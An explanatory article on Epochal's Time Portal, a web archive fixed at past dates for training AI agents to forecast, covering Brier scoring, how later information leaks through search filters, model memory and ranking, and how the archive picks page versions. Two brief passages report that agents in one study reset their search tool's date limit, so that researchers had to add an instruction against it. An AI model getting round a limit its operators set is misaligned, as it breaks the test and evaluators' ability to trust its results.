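# Epochal Time Portal: a web archive fixed at a past date for training AI agents to forecast

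## What Time Portal is and what it is for

Time Portal is a web archive, with tools for reading it, that lets an AI agent work as if the present were a chosen date in the past. An agent here is an AI model that works in steps and uses tools such as web search and a command line. Time Portal is the first product of Epochal, a company launched on 24 November 2026 by three co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The main use of Time Portal is to give agents practice at forecasting. A developer picks a question that was still open on some past date and places an agent at that date. The agent searches the web as it then stood and gives a probability. The developer already knows what happened and can mark the answer immediately.

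The developer places the agent at a chosen moment, called the as-of date, and nothing from after it should reach the agent. 东方财富网's *xAI三名元老创办Epochal押注AI预测 称“超人类水平的预测将重塑几乎所有行业* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, cites Epochal's developer documentation as describing three tools for this: web search, page fetching and a sandbox. Search covers pages that existed at the as-of date. Fetching opens a given web address in a version from no later than that date. A stored copy of a page, with its collection time, is called a capture. The sandbox is an isolated Linux computer where the agent can run programs, and its clock, software and downloads match the as-of date. Tools that return only what was available at that date make up a point-in-time environment. The forecasts come from whatever agent the developer connects to Time Portal, not from Time Portal itself.

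A screenshot in Le Monde Informatique's *Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l’IA prédictive* (2026) shows the interface with the as-of date set to 31 December 1995 and a question about whether a computer can beat a chess champion. An agent searching at that date should find articles about the chess programs of the time, but no reports from May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. The example illustrates the idea well but would make a poor exercise, because the result appears many times in the training text of any current language model, and setting the archive to an earlier date doesn't remove that knowledge.

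*Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) reports Epochal's claim that the archive holds more than 1 trillion pages from the past 30 years, with timing down to the minute on busy sites. For a page that the archive captured rarely, the latest version before the as-of date may be much older. One company post speaks of "trillions" of pages. It may be counting web addresses, since *xAI联创张国栋戴自航创业，90天搓出互联网时光机* (量子位, 2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, says Epochal tracks more than 7 trillion addresses and holds more than 1 trillion historical pages. The same article dates the archive from 1996 to 2026, which would put the chess question one day before the archive begins. All these figures are the company's own.

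### The company and its plans

Guodong Zhang, Epochal's chief executive, led pretraining for xAI's Grok models, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Zihang Dai worked on Transformer-XL and XLNet, two influential language-model designs from 2019. Manuel Kroiss helped build AlphaStar at DeepMind, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, and according to 量子位, the three left within weeks of one another that spring. Epochal's named staff also include Alex Bocharoff, an engineer formerly at Cloudflare and xAI, and Frank Luan, who ran a data team at xAI. Other staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

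Zhang has reportedly put $100 million of his own money into Epochal. Bloomberg attributed the figure to an unnamed source, according to *Выходцы из xAI Илона Маска запустили ИИ-стартап для предсказания будущего* (2026), a summary in the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ (Kommersant). A representative of Epochal declined to comment on funding. In their retellings, Constantin writes that Zhang has already put the money in, while 东方财富网 writes that he will. Nobody has named another investor.

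Epochal says its team built Time Portal in 90 days, and Zhang calls it a warm-up project. Developers can sign up on Epochal's website for a free, limited version, while larger customers contact its sales staff. Users can try Time Portal in a browser playground or call it from other software through an interface. 东方财富网 also lists a command-line tool, client libraries for the programming languages Rust and Python, and an MCP server, which lets an AI agent call Time Portal directly through a common standard for connecting models to tools. When 量子位's reporter tried the service in late November, it worked only for users in the United States. Epochal has not disclosed where the archived pages came from.

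Epochal's larger plan is to build its own model to help people make decisions. In its launch statement, the company argues that forecasting beyond human level would reshape almost every industry, because every decision is a forecast. That is partly right, but a decision also depends on what the person wants, which a forecast can't supply. Training on past events has a further limit. Someone deciding whether to close a factory needs to know what is likely to happen if it closes and if it stays open. If the firm closed it, an archive can hold years of reporting on what came next, but none on what would have happened had it stayed open. Practice on past events can therefore teach an agent to judge what will happen, but its estimates of what would have happened under a different choice mostly go unscored.

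### Why train on the past

According to Constantin, Epochal's case for Time Portal is that today's language models learn from an internet where they can already see how things turned out, whereas people have to choose before they know the result. 量子位 reports that the founders also describe AI as having read nearly everything but having almost no experience of living through events.

Developers do not normally train a model on text in date order. A 1995 magazine article on the limits of chess computers goes into the same collection as a later newspaper report of Kasparov's defeat, and the model may be trained on the report first. It learns to continue both texts, but it never has to estimate a probability from the evidence available in 1995 and then have that estimate compared with the outcome. The model therefore learns a lot about events but gets little practice at predicting them from the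 incomplete evidence people had beforehand.

Such models may still forecast well. 雷峰网's *xAI 三杰造了台「互联网时光机」*, an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes two established approaches. One uses models of numerical series, such as Nixtla's TimeGPT and Google's TimesFM, which find regular patterns in past figures. They do well on sales or electricity demand but fail when a war or a new policy breaks the pattern. The other has a language model work as a human analyst would, looking up news, reading company accounts and checking sources against each other. Mantic, a company that takes the second approach, beat every human entrant in an international forecasting contest in 2026, before Time Portal came out. According to the article, the remaining difficulty is that training is too inefficient for the models to improve quickly.

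Training a model to forecast events that haven't happened yet is inefficient because the trainer has to wait for the outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and its trainers adjust it towards the attempts that earned more reward. One complete attempt by an agent at one question is called a rollout. This method suits computer code very well, because the trainer can run a program against its tests and get a result almost immediately. A forecast about an election or a merger may take months or years to prove right or wrong, and until then there is no reward to learn from. Asking thousands of questions at once produces more outcomes but doesn't shorten the wait. If each question takes a month to settle and each round of training has to build on the results of the last, the trainer can complete only twelve rounds a year.

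An agent can train without waiting for outcomes by using resolved questions, which are forecasting questions whose outcomes are already known. Pastcasting is forecasting such a question as though its outcome were still unknown. The reward is available as soon as the agent answers, so a round of training lasts only as long as the agent's research and the computation that follows. Faisal (2026), in *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million to Teach AI*, compares this to backtesting, in which traders test a strategy on old market prices before risking money on it.

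Besides saving time, replays make it easier to compare models. In a replay, an agent runs on a question again with its tools set to an earlier date, such as 31 December 1995. A developer can give last month's model and this month's model the same question and the same evidence and see which does better. On live questions, the two models would face different events, or the same event with different amounts of news available, and this would cause part of any difference in their scores.

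All of this depends on the replayed web closely resembling the real one. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, a paper about another system for reconstructing past states of the web, says that live testing gives slow feedback, while the usual replays are less realistic because they confine the agent to a fixed database assembled in advance. An agent given forty chosen articles does not have to work out what to search for or notice that a promising source is worthless, both of which a working forecaster must do. A searchable archive of a trillion pages is meant to make the agent do both. Epochal's own evidence that this works is a test on 347 prediction-market questions, in which replayed forecasts were close to the live ones.

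### Scoring a forecast

The founders describe time as a universal verifier because forecasts can be checked against what eventually happens, much as mathematics problems can be checked against correct answers and code against tests. However, forecasts come as probabilities. If an agent gives an event a 70% chance and the event does not happen, that single outcome does not show whether the forecast was wrong, since an event with a true 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten.

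The usual answer is to score many forecasts and take the average. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions. For $N$ questions with forecasts $f_i$ and outcomes $o_i$,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2.$$

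Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. A forecast of 0% or 100% scores 0 if it is right and 1, the worst possible score, if it is wrong.

The squaring makes honesty the best policy. If an event truly has probability $p$ and the forecaster says $f$, the score to expect is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

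The first term on the right is zero when the forecaster states the true probability, and it grows as the stated probability moves away from the true one in either direction. If the true chance is 70%, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 90% gives 0.25, the same as saying 50%. The Brier score can therefore be used as a reward in training, because an agent that learns to lower it is learning to state probabilities that match the evidence.

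The forecaster can't change the second term, $p(1-p)$. It is largest when an event is as likely to happen as not and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain, so easy questions lower everyone's scores. Brier scores are comparable only when they come from the same questions, asked at the same time.

### Three routes for leakage

An agent that has found out the answer will also score close to zero, and a trainer who looks only at the score cannot tell it from an excellent forecaster. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it rewards whatever the agent did to get that score. Leakage occurs when information from after the as-of date reaches the forecaster, which can happen in three ways.

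- The agent's tools can leak, as when a search for the past returns a page that someone edited after the event.
- The model's memory can leak, if the event took place before the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing.
- The choice of questions can leak, because a person who writes questions in hindsight tends to ask about things that turned out to matter, and a question about whether some obscure bank will fail by March already hints that it did.

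Time Portal's date controls address the first of these. 雷峰网 describes memory as a problem that Epochal has not fully solved, because a question about the 2008 financial crisis tests a model's recall, however well the sandbox hides the present. The thirty-year archive therefore provides less than thirty years of usable questions, and for a recent model the period after its training cutoff may be only months. Whoever sets the questions is also responsible for choosing ones that don't give away their own answers, since even perfect dates in the archive can't prevent that.

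## How later information gets into a search of the past

The easiest way to limit an agent to information from before a past date is to give it an ordinary search engine with a date filter. Google's "before:" operator, for example, limits results to pages that Google dates earlier than a given day. Most tests of AI forecasters on resolved questions have relied on filters like this or on the publication dates printed on the pages.

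A date filter selects web addresses, but the agent still gets each page as it is today. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai and colleagues explain that a search engine gives each address a single date, which it estimates from when the page was created, when the engine first indexed it and what dates appear in its text. One date cannot describe a page whose content keeps changing. The engine also searches today's index, which lacks pages that their owners have since deleted or put behind a paywall. An agent with its filter set to November 2021 therefore misses some information that was available that month and sees some that was added later.

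### Old dates on new information

The simplest failure is a page that keeps its date while its owner updates it. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question from November 2021 on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's date filter returned a missile-test database that first appeared in 2017. Its owners had kept adding launches through 2023, so it contained the answer.

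Some pages update automatically but keep the same address and an old date. Yahoo Finance's table of past share prices, for example, runs up to the present day. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system of that name, describes asking a search service about the fashion company Tapestry with the date limit set to 21 July 2024. The answer included the share price on 23 July 2025, taken from a live price display on a financial website. A similar request about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi returned his results from December 2024 and January 2025, because the service had read the current Wikipedia article.

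Figures can also change after the event without any visible sign. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed the earnings it had reported for 1998 to 2001. Many financial databases no longer hold the original figures. An agent set to early 2001 that used such a database would see the corrected earnings, although investors at the time had only the false ones.

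A page's main text can be old while the material around it is new. For the same missile question, the filter returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

The date on a page may also be wrong. One page in the audit by El Lahib and colleagues gave 2020 as its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, with results limited to January to September 2024. The search returned a page dated 14 January 2024 that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel Committee announced that October. A program that rechecks the printed date would let both pages through.

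An agent can even learn the outcome from what a page leaves out. One question in the audit, opened in October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The filter returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that covered 1951 to 2025 and listed no war.

### Ranking by what later mattered

The order of search results could reveal later events even if every page were free of later facts. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. Wuhan is a city of many millions, but the results prominently featured its Institute of Virology, which later became famous in the argument over the origin of COVID-19. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, a connection few people would have made before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. These examples are only suggestive,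 because nobody can rerun Google's 2018 ranking for comparison. But later information probably does affect the order, because the engine ranks old pages using models and links that date from after the events.

This leakage is hard to filter out because each page really is old. An agent asked in 2018 about health risks in China would get search results that already pointed to the right laboratory. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking with an older model, or with a simple method based only on how often the search words appear and how rare they are. Both would probably give worse results. A frozen collection of pages has the same bias if a present-day engine ranks it, so Time Portal's stored captures don't rule out this leakage by themselves.

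The agent may also undo the date setting. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o a Google search tool with an adjustable end date and asked them to fill in missing words in the abstracts of papers on scientific breakthroughs. The agents' results varied with the end date, though less for the stronger models. The study didn't measure leakage into forecasts, but the researchers noticed that agents tended to reset the date and had to add an instruction against it. Setting the date in the software that runs the search is safer because the agent can't change it there.

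### How often it happens

El Lahib and colleagues ran the largest audit of date filters. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and set the as-of date for each to the day the question opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 searches per question, and the researchers collected about 100 pages per question from Google, 38,879 in all. They did the same on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b graded every page from 0, for no relevant later information, to 4, for a page that reveals the answer. A grade of 3 meant strong evidence short of the answer.

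| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any information from after the as-of date | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page graded 2 or higher (a weak hint) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Questions with at least one page graded 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The grades are fairly reliable. On 134 pages that two people had also graded, the model's grade matched theirs 76% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as one grade, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. The percentages for questions depend on how many pages the researchers collected, and an agent that opens ten pages would run into fewer leaks than one that opens a hundred. But a good agent looks for the pages most relevant to the question, and a page that contains the answer is likely to be among them.

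Leakage was worse for older dates. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the as-of date fell in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it fell in 2025. Pages accumulate updates as they age, so a date filter is least reliable for the distant dates that a thirty-year archive is meant to make available.

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured how filtering search results affects forecasting scores. Four models answered the same 300 questions three times under each of three conditions: without search, with date-filtered search, and with date-filtered search from which another model had removed results containing later information. GLM-5 scored 45 out of 100 without search, 72 with the date filter alone and 56 with both filters. The other three models showed the same order, and the date filter alone gave scores 12.65 to 16.35 points higher than both filters together.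 In the study's main test, which used both filters, only 11 points separated the best of 27 model configurations from the worst. Readers who compare published scores without knowing how each team filtered its search could easily mistake a difference in filtering for a difference in skill.

Some of that gap comes from the loss of legitimate evidence rather than the removal of leaks. The second filter kept only 40 to 43% of the search results, and it discarded useful material such as schedules of coming events and speculation about them. It also removed nearly all the leaks. In a separate check of 10,000 results that had passed both filters, 137 still reported events from after the as-of date.

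Alur and colleagues found far less leakage in their own system. They estimated that about 1.65% of search responses contained later information. They had also blocked a list of web addresses that often leaked, which may partly explain the low rate. Removing every response their automated checker flagged changed the system's Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. However, the checker missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample of 502 responses, so this test left some leaks in place. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, takes the strictest view, arguing that even the slightest hint from the future makes a test on past events invalid. The result still counts against that view, because a hint can spoil one question but barely change the average over hundreds.

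Leak rates per search can understate the risk per question, though, because an agent searches many times and may need only one leak. Chai and colleagues' multi-agent system made about 47 rounds of tool calls per question. If each round had an independent 1.65% chance of leaking, 54% of questions would have at least one leak. Real leaks cluster on certain sites and topics, so the true share would be lower, but still many times 1.65%.

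### Filtering by content

The second filter in *OracleProto* is a language model that reads each result before the agent does and removes anything that seems to come from after the cutoff date. This is a common approach, and Chai and colleagues built their whole system around it, on top of the live web. In a check of 150 searches and 150 page visits, their filter missed 2 of 26 leaks in the search results and none of 41 in the pages. It also blocked 14 of the 109 safe pages. One was a *Variety* article that predicted the Oscar nominations two days before the announcement. A forecaster should be able to use such evidence, but the filter classified it as revealing the answer.

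Chai and colleagues prefer errors of this kind because an agent that loses one article can usually find similar evidence elsewhere, but one that sees the answer no longer has to forecast. The argument is good for widely covered news but weaker for obscure questions, where the blocked page may be the only good source.

Deleting pages causes another problem, which Paleka and colleagues point out. Suppose an article said in March that a merger was almost certain, and its editors rewrote it in June after the merger failed. A content filter removes the June version but can't restore the March one, which would have misled the agent, so the agent forecasts better than it would have in March. An archive that holds the March capture can return it, and Epochal's design depends on having such captures.

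### What leakage does to a score

El Lahib and colleagues tested how leaked pages affect forecasts, using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each with at least one page that revealed the answer. They gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for the same questions. With no pages, its Brier score was 0.244, hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. An average of 73.5 clean pages per question barely improved the score, to 0.242. With only the leaked pages graded 3 or 4, about five per question, the score fell by more than half, to 0.108.

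In a full test, only some questions leak. Let $h$ be the average Brier score of honest forecasts, $q$ the share of questions that leak, and $\ell$ the average score on those questions. If the leaked questions are no harder than the rest, the reported score is

$$B = (1-q)\,h + q\,\ell.$$

Suppose an agent's honest forecasts score 0.20 on average. It finds the answer to 30% of the questions and assigns 98% probability to the right outcome on those. Its score on them is $\ell = 0.02^2 = 0.0004$, so the reported score is $0.7 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.0004$, or about 0.14. The agent seems to have improved by 0.06 without forecasting any better. For comparison, Alur and colleagues tried six well-known models in their system on one set of prediction-market questions, and the best and worst differed by 0.03.

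Assuming 98% confidence makes sense for an agent that recognises the answer and relies on it. gpt-oss-120b sometimes misread what it found or did not rely on it. Using its average of 0.108 on leaked questions, the same calculation gives 0.17. Stronger models should read leaked pages more accurately, so the distortion is likely to grow as models improve.

The effect of leakage also depends on which questions leak. If an agent without leaked information would give an event 90% and it happens, seeing the answer lowers the agent's Brier score by at most 0.01. If the agent would give it 10% and it happens, seeing the answer lowers the score by up to 0.81. Similarly, under Zhang and Stadie's model in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), leakage has the most effect on outcomes that surprised the crowd, though their study is mainly about memory. Surprising events also attract heavy coverage,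 so leaked pages about them should be easy to find. Suppose the agent's score without leakage still averages 0.20 overall, but averages 0.35 on the 30% of questions that leak. If leaked answers let the agent forecast those questions perfectly, its reported score falls to about 0.095.

### A better searcher can outrank a better forecaster

Leaks can change the ranking of agents because agents search differently. If every agent found the same leaks, the scores would all be too good but the ranking might stay the same. The agent above would score 0.20 without leaks, but its reported score is 0.14. A second agent that would score 0.18 without leaks is the better forecaster, but it searches less persistently and finds the answer to only 10% of the questions, so its reported score is $0.9 \times 0.18$, or about 0.16. The weaker forecaster therefore ranks higher, as it would with any share of leaked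 questions above 19%.

Alur and colleagues had this problem when they tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in their system on questions from prediction markets. It scored 0.108, where lower is better, compared with 0.111 for the market prices and 0.120 for the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4. After looking more closely, the researchers called its apparent win over the market "a mirage". About 17% of its news searches had returned later information, affecting 57% of the questions, and it had made better use of these leaks than the other models had.

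The results of Chai and colleagues show a smaller reversal. They ran five models on 61 questions, first with the whole present-day web and then with their content filter. GLM-5 led GPT-5.4 by 3 points out of 100 on the open web, but GPT-5.4 led by 2 with the filter on. Differences that small may be chance. Scores fell much more, by between 25 and 37 points for every model, but that shows the effect of an unrestricted web, not of a date filter.

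A badly chosen as-of date can also let agents find the answer, even when the filters work. In Ma and colleagues' test, one question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. The dataset gave 8 June as the resolution date, so the agents could read anything dated up to 7 June. A report from 7 June named the three drivers. GPT-5.3 Codex at its default setting answered without searching and got none of them. The same model at its low reasoning setting ran two searches, found the report and got all three. The evaluator has to choose an as-of date earlier than the day the outcome first became public, which may be before the recorded resolution date.

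### Signs of leakage in an agent's log

Zhang and Stadie prove that test results on past questions alone cannot separate skill from leakage, so an evaluator needs other information. For leakage through search, much of that information is in the agent's log, if the evaluator has saved the agent's reasoning and the full text of every search result and page. Running the searches again later is no substitute for saving the text, because the live web will have changed.

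The clearest sign of later information is a date in the source that falls after the as-of date. The date at the top of the page is the least useful one to check. Chai and colleagues found a search result dated 17 April 2019 whose text gave the cinema box office for 13–15 March 2026. An evaluator should also search the web address, body text, tables and lists of related articles for later dates. Many of these dates will be harmless. A copyright notice with a later year gives no information about the question, and an article from 2024 may properly mention an election due in 2026. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, had a model check 2,272 saved search results and found that the hard part was distinguishing reports of events that had happened from mentions of scheduled ones.

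Sudden near-certainty is another sign of leakage, especially when the agent stops searching straight afterwards. One of Chai and colleagues' questions asked for the closing value of the Nikkei, Japan's main share index, on 23 January 2026. With the open web, GPT-5.4 found 53,846.87 in the summary of its first search result and gave that as its answer without opening a page. Another question asked for the highest price of Apple shares that day. The model answered $249.41, correct to the cent, in all three of its runs. With the filter on, its three answers were $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40. A forecaster is very unlikely to predict a share price to the cent three times running, so an exact match on a question about numbers is stronger evidence of leakage than high confidence is on a yes-or-no question.

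High confidence alone is weak evidence of a leak, because some questions are easy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a simple screen that marks a question as probably leaked if three models all gave the actual outcome a probability above 95%. It flagged 154 of 568 questions. Some of these may have had obvious answers, and any real leaks came through the models' memory, because they had no search tools. The screen is useful for deciding which logs to read first, but it can't detect cases where an agent found the answer and misread it.

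Leaks may also show up in the agent's reasoning. The checker that Alur and colleagues used looks for statements of the actual outcome, the past tense about events after the as-of date, and information that was available only later. People confirmed 16 of the 81 responses it flagged in their sample as leaks, and 9 of the 421 it passed were also leaks. A checker of this kind can clear most of a log, but a person has to read the responses it flags. The evaluator should also check the date setting on every search, because some agents in the study by Xian and colleagues reset theirs.

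When one page looks suspicious, the evaluator can run the question again without it. If the forecast drops from 98% to 60%, it relied heavily on that page, but the evaluator still has to read the page to see whether it was a leak or just good evidence. If the leak is confirmed, the evaluator should drop the question for every agent, including those that never found the page, so that all of them are scored on the same questions.

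## How Time Portal holds an agent at a past date

In 2022 the Mexican Congress considered a bill to end daylight saving time in most of the country. The lower house passed it on 28 September and the Senate on 26 October. Suppose a developer places an agent at noon on 15 October, between the two votes, and asks how likely the bill is to become law by the end of the year. The question, like the chess one, would be a poor exercise for a recent model, but it shows what each of Time Portal's tools has to do.

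The agent first searches for news about the bill. The results should include articles about the September vote and guesses about the Senate, but no report of the Senate's decision. The agent then opens one of the articles and gets the text from the last capture before noon on 15 October, even if the newspaper rewrote the article in November. Finally, the agent runs a short program in the sandbox to count the days left in 2022. The sandbox's clock is set to 15 October 2022, so the program returns 77. With today's clock, it would find that the deadline passed years ago.

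According to 东方财富网, Epochal promises in its developer documentation that the agent sees nothing published or captured after the chosen moment. The content filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* relies on a model to judge each text, but Time Portal only has to compare each capture's time with the chosen moment. A program can do that without mistakes if the archive has the right time for every capture.

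### Choosing a version of a page

Time Portal's index links each web address to the versions of the page over the years, according to TEKIOS's *Epochal es una plataforma de agentes de IA que analiza el internet* (2026). A conventional database would store a start time and an end time for every version. Whenever a page changed, the system would have to add the new version and then fill in the previous version's end time. 雷峰网 reports that Epochal avoided this design because it becomes error-prone when many pages change at once. If the system fails to fill in one end time, two versions of a page both appear to be current.

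Epochal stores only the time at which each version took effect. It adds each new version as a new record and never alters the old ones. When an agent opens a page, the system finds the address and takes the latest version from no later than the as-of date. If a page has versions from times $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$ and the as-of date is $T$, the agent gets the version from

$$t_k = \max\{\,t_i : t_i \le T\,\}.$$

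If no $t_i$ is early enough, the agent gets no page. The end times are unnecessary because each version lasts until the next one starts. 雷峰网 reports that the change removed about half of the version-tracking code and made queries about twice as fast. Other databases offer the same kind of lookup. For example, MarkLogic's *dls.asOfQuery* finds the most recent version of each document created before a given time.

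Suppose the archive has three captures of a newspaper's page about the Mexican bill. The capture from 6 July covers the president's proposal, the one from 29 September covers the vote in the lower house, and the one from 27 October covers the Senate's approval. The table compares Epochal's rule with the simpler rule of returning the capture nearest in time.

| As-of date | Nearest capture | Latest capture up to the as-of date |
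|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2022 | 6 July | None |
| 15 October 2022 | 27 October | 29 September |
| 1 November 2022 | 27 October | 27 October |

On 15 October, the nearest capture is from twelve days later and reveals the Senate vote. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, the best-known public web archive, returns the nearest capture, which is rarely a problem for a person browsing old pages. 量子位 describes an example from Epochal in which the nearest capture came only 72 seconds after the as-of date, and Time Portal returned an older one instead. Even a gap that short can matter if the page announces lottery numbers or an election result.

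As long as the capture times are correct, this rule keeps the agent from seeing anything published after its date, though the agent can miss material published before it. On 15 October, the agent gets a copy of the page that is sixteen days old. If the newspaper added a count of senators in favour on 10 October, and no crawler visited between then and the 15th, the agent misses valuable evidence that any reader in Mexico could have seen.

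Adding records without changing old ones also makes it easy to fill gaps. If Epochal obtains more captures from 2022, it can add them with their 2022 times. But an agent that opens the same page at the same as-of date may then get a different text from the one it got last month. This is a problem for a developer who wants to test two models on identical evidence several months apart. One solution is to also store the time each record entered the archive. CortexDB's *Temporal Queries*, the documentation for another database, describes records that store the start and end of two periods: when the information was valid and when the database held it. The press accounts of Time Portal mention only one time per version, so a developer should save the text of every result here too.

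### Crawl delay and the date of a page

Pages reach an archive late because a crawler, the program that collects them, has to visit each address. If a crawler visits a page every thirty days, its latest capture is on average fifteen days old. 量子位 reports that Epochal's crawler can fetch more than 10 billion pages a day. At 10 billion a day, it would need 700 days to visit each of the 7 trillion addresses Epochal tracks once. If it visits news sites every few minutes, it must leave many other pages unvisited for years.

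An archive could make pages visible sooner by using the publication date printed on them instead of the capture time. An article published at nine in the morning would then be visible from nine, even if the crawler reached it the next day. However, the crawler might have collected a version that the newspaper corrected overnight, and the agent would see the correction too early. Time zones add a smaller risk. An article stamped 20:00 in Mexico City on 26 October 2022 was published at 01:00 on 27 October in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If a program mistook the printed time for UTC, the article would become visible five hours early.

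GDELT Cloud's *As-of claims and coding latency*, the documentation for a database of world events, warns about the same confusion. Each event has two dates, the day it happened and the later day when the database recorded it. The documentation calls mixing them up the easiest way to build a backtest that "looks brilliant and is wrong".

It is not entirely clear whether Epochal uses a page's publication date, its capture date, or both. 雷峰网 writes of the time a version "took effect", which could mean either date. 东方财富网 uses the documentation's wording, "published or captured", which suggests that both dates must fall before the as-of date. That would be the safest rule, but it would exclude more pages than using either date alone.

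Epochal is too new for its own crawler to have captured pages in 1998 or 2015. Its old pages must either come from other archives, which recorded the capture times, or have been fetched in 2026 and dated from their text. The second method would bring back the main failures of an ordinary date filter. Ninety days of crawling at 10 billion pages a day would produce 900 billion pages, close to the size of the archive. That would fit the second possibility, but it may be a coincidence, and the crawler may have spent some of that time collecting old captures from other archives. Developers should still ask Epochal how many pages from before 2026 have a capture time that was recorded when they were collected. For any page without one, Time Portal gives no more protection than the date printed on the page.

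### Deleted pages

If an archive records only when each version of a page took effect, it doesn't show when a page was deleted, because a deletion creates no new version to replace the last one. Suppose the newspaper took down its page about the bill on 5 October. The agent on 15 October would still receive the text from 29 September, although a person who tried the address that day would have seen an error message. The old text doesn't leak the future, but sometimes the deletion itself is evidence, as when a company quietly removes a product from its website a month before cancelling it. An archive can handle this by recording that the page was missing at a given time. Neither 雷峰网 nor 量子位 mentions such records in Time Portal.

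The archive cannot recover a page that its owner removed before any crawler reached it. The Memento Project, which promotes a standard way to request past versions of pages from web archives, notes that this works only where an old version exists. Most such gaps only deprive the agent of evidence.

Gaps in an archive can still reveal the future if they depend on what happened later. For example, if an archive collected its pages about the start-ups of 2010 from websites still online in 2026, most of the failed companies would be missing, because their websites closed with them. An agent asked in 2010 which of two companies would survive could answer correctly by choosing the one with more search results, even though every page it read was genuine. An archive whose crawlers chose their pages at the time doesn't have this problem, which is another reason to ask where the old captures came from.

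### Searching thin years and crowded ones

Search has to apply the date limit to the whole archive at once. According to 量子位, Epochal required that an agent placed in 1998 wait no longer for results than one placed in 2026. This is difficult because the archive has far fewer pages from the 1990s than from recent years, and a search engine designed for recent pages would waste most of its work on pages the agent can't see.

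For keyword searches, 雷峰网 reports that Time Portal estimates how many pages the agent's period contains, then chooses whether to filter by date or by keyword first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the archive holds a trillion pages, that 100 million of them date from 1998 or earlier, and that one page in 500 contains the word "election". For an agent in 1998, filtering by date first leaves 100 million pages to search, while looking up the word first finds 2 billion pages, all but 200,000 of which must then be discarded. For an agent in late 2026, the date excludes almost nothing, so starting with it would leave nearly a trillion pages to search, while starting with the word leaves 2 billion.

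Both orders give the same results if the engine completes both steps. In practice, a fast engine often keeps only its best few thousand matches from the first step. If it looks for "election" first, those matches may all date from after 1998, and the agent gets an empty list even though the archive has 200,000 suitable pages. A bad choice of order can therefore hide pages the agent should see, but later pages would leak only if the engine skipped the date check altogether.

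Time Portal also searches by meaning, using vector search. A model turns each page into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that pages with similar meanings have similar vectors. The engine then turns the agent's query into a vector and finds the pages closest to it. Comparing the query with a trillion pages would take too long, so large search engines use an approximate method that examines only the most promising parts of the collection. This works well when the agent's date is in 2026, because almost any page the search finds is early enough to show, but when the date is in 1998, nearly all the promising pages are too late and the search can miss the few that qualify. 雷峰网 reports that when a period has few pages, Time Portal switches to an exact scan, which compares the query with every page the agent is allowed to see. A further improvement doubled the speed of this step.

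The exact scan removes one cause of missing past pages, but the vectors can still leak the future, a bias like the one in Google's results for "wuhan". The model that produces the vectors learns which meanings are similar from its training text. If that text includes 2023, it contains the name Silicon Valley Bank next to the words "bank run" thousands of times, because the bank failed in March of that year. When an agent placed in January 2023 searches for banks at risk of a run, the model may rank an ordinary article about Silicon Valley Bank ahead of articles about banks that looked weaker at the time. Keyword search is less exposed, although an engine that weights words by rarity would also need to count only the pages from before the as-of date.

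Using older models, as Paleka and colleagues suggest for ranking, would take a lot of computing here, because Epochal would need one for each period and would have to process the same pages again with each model. 量子位 reports that one index covers all thirty years, which makes a single modern model more likely. The press accounts don't identify the model or its training date. Of the parts of Time Portal described so far, this model is the most likely to leak later information even when everything works as designed.

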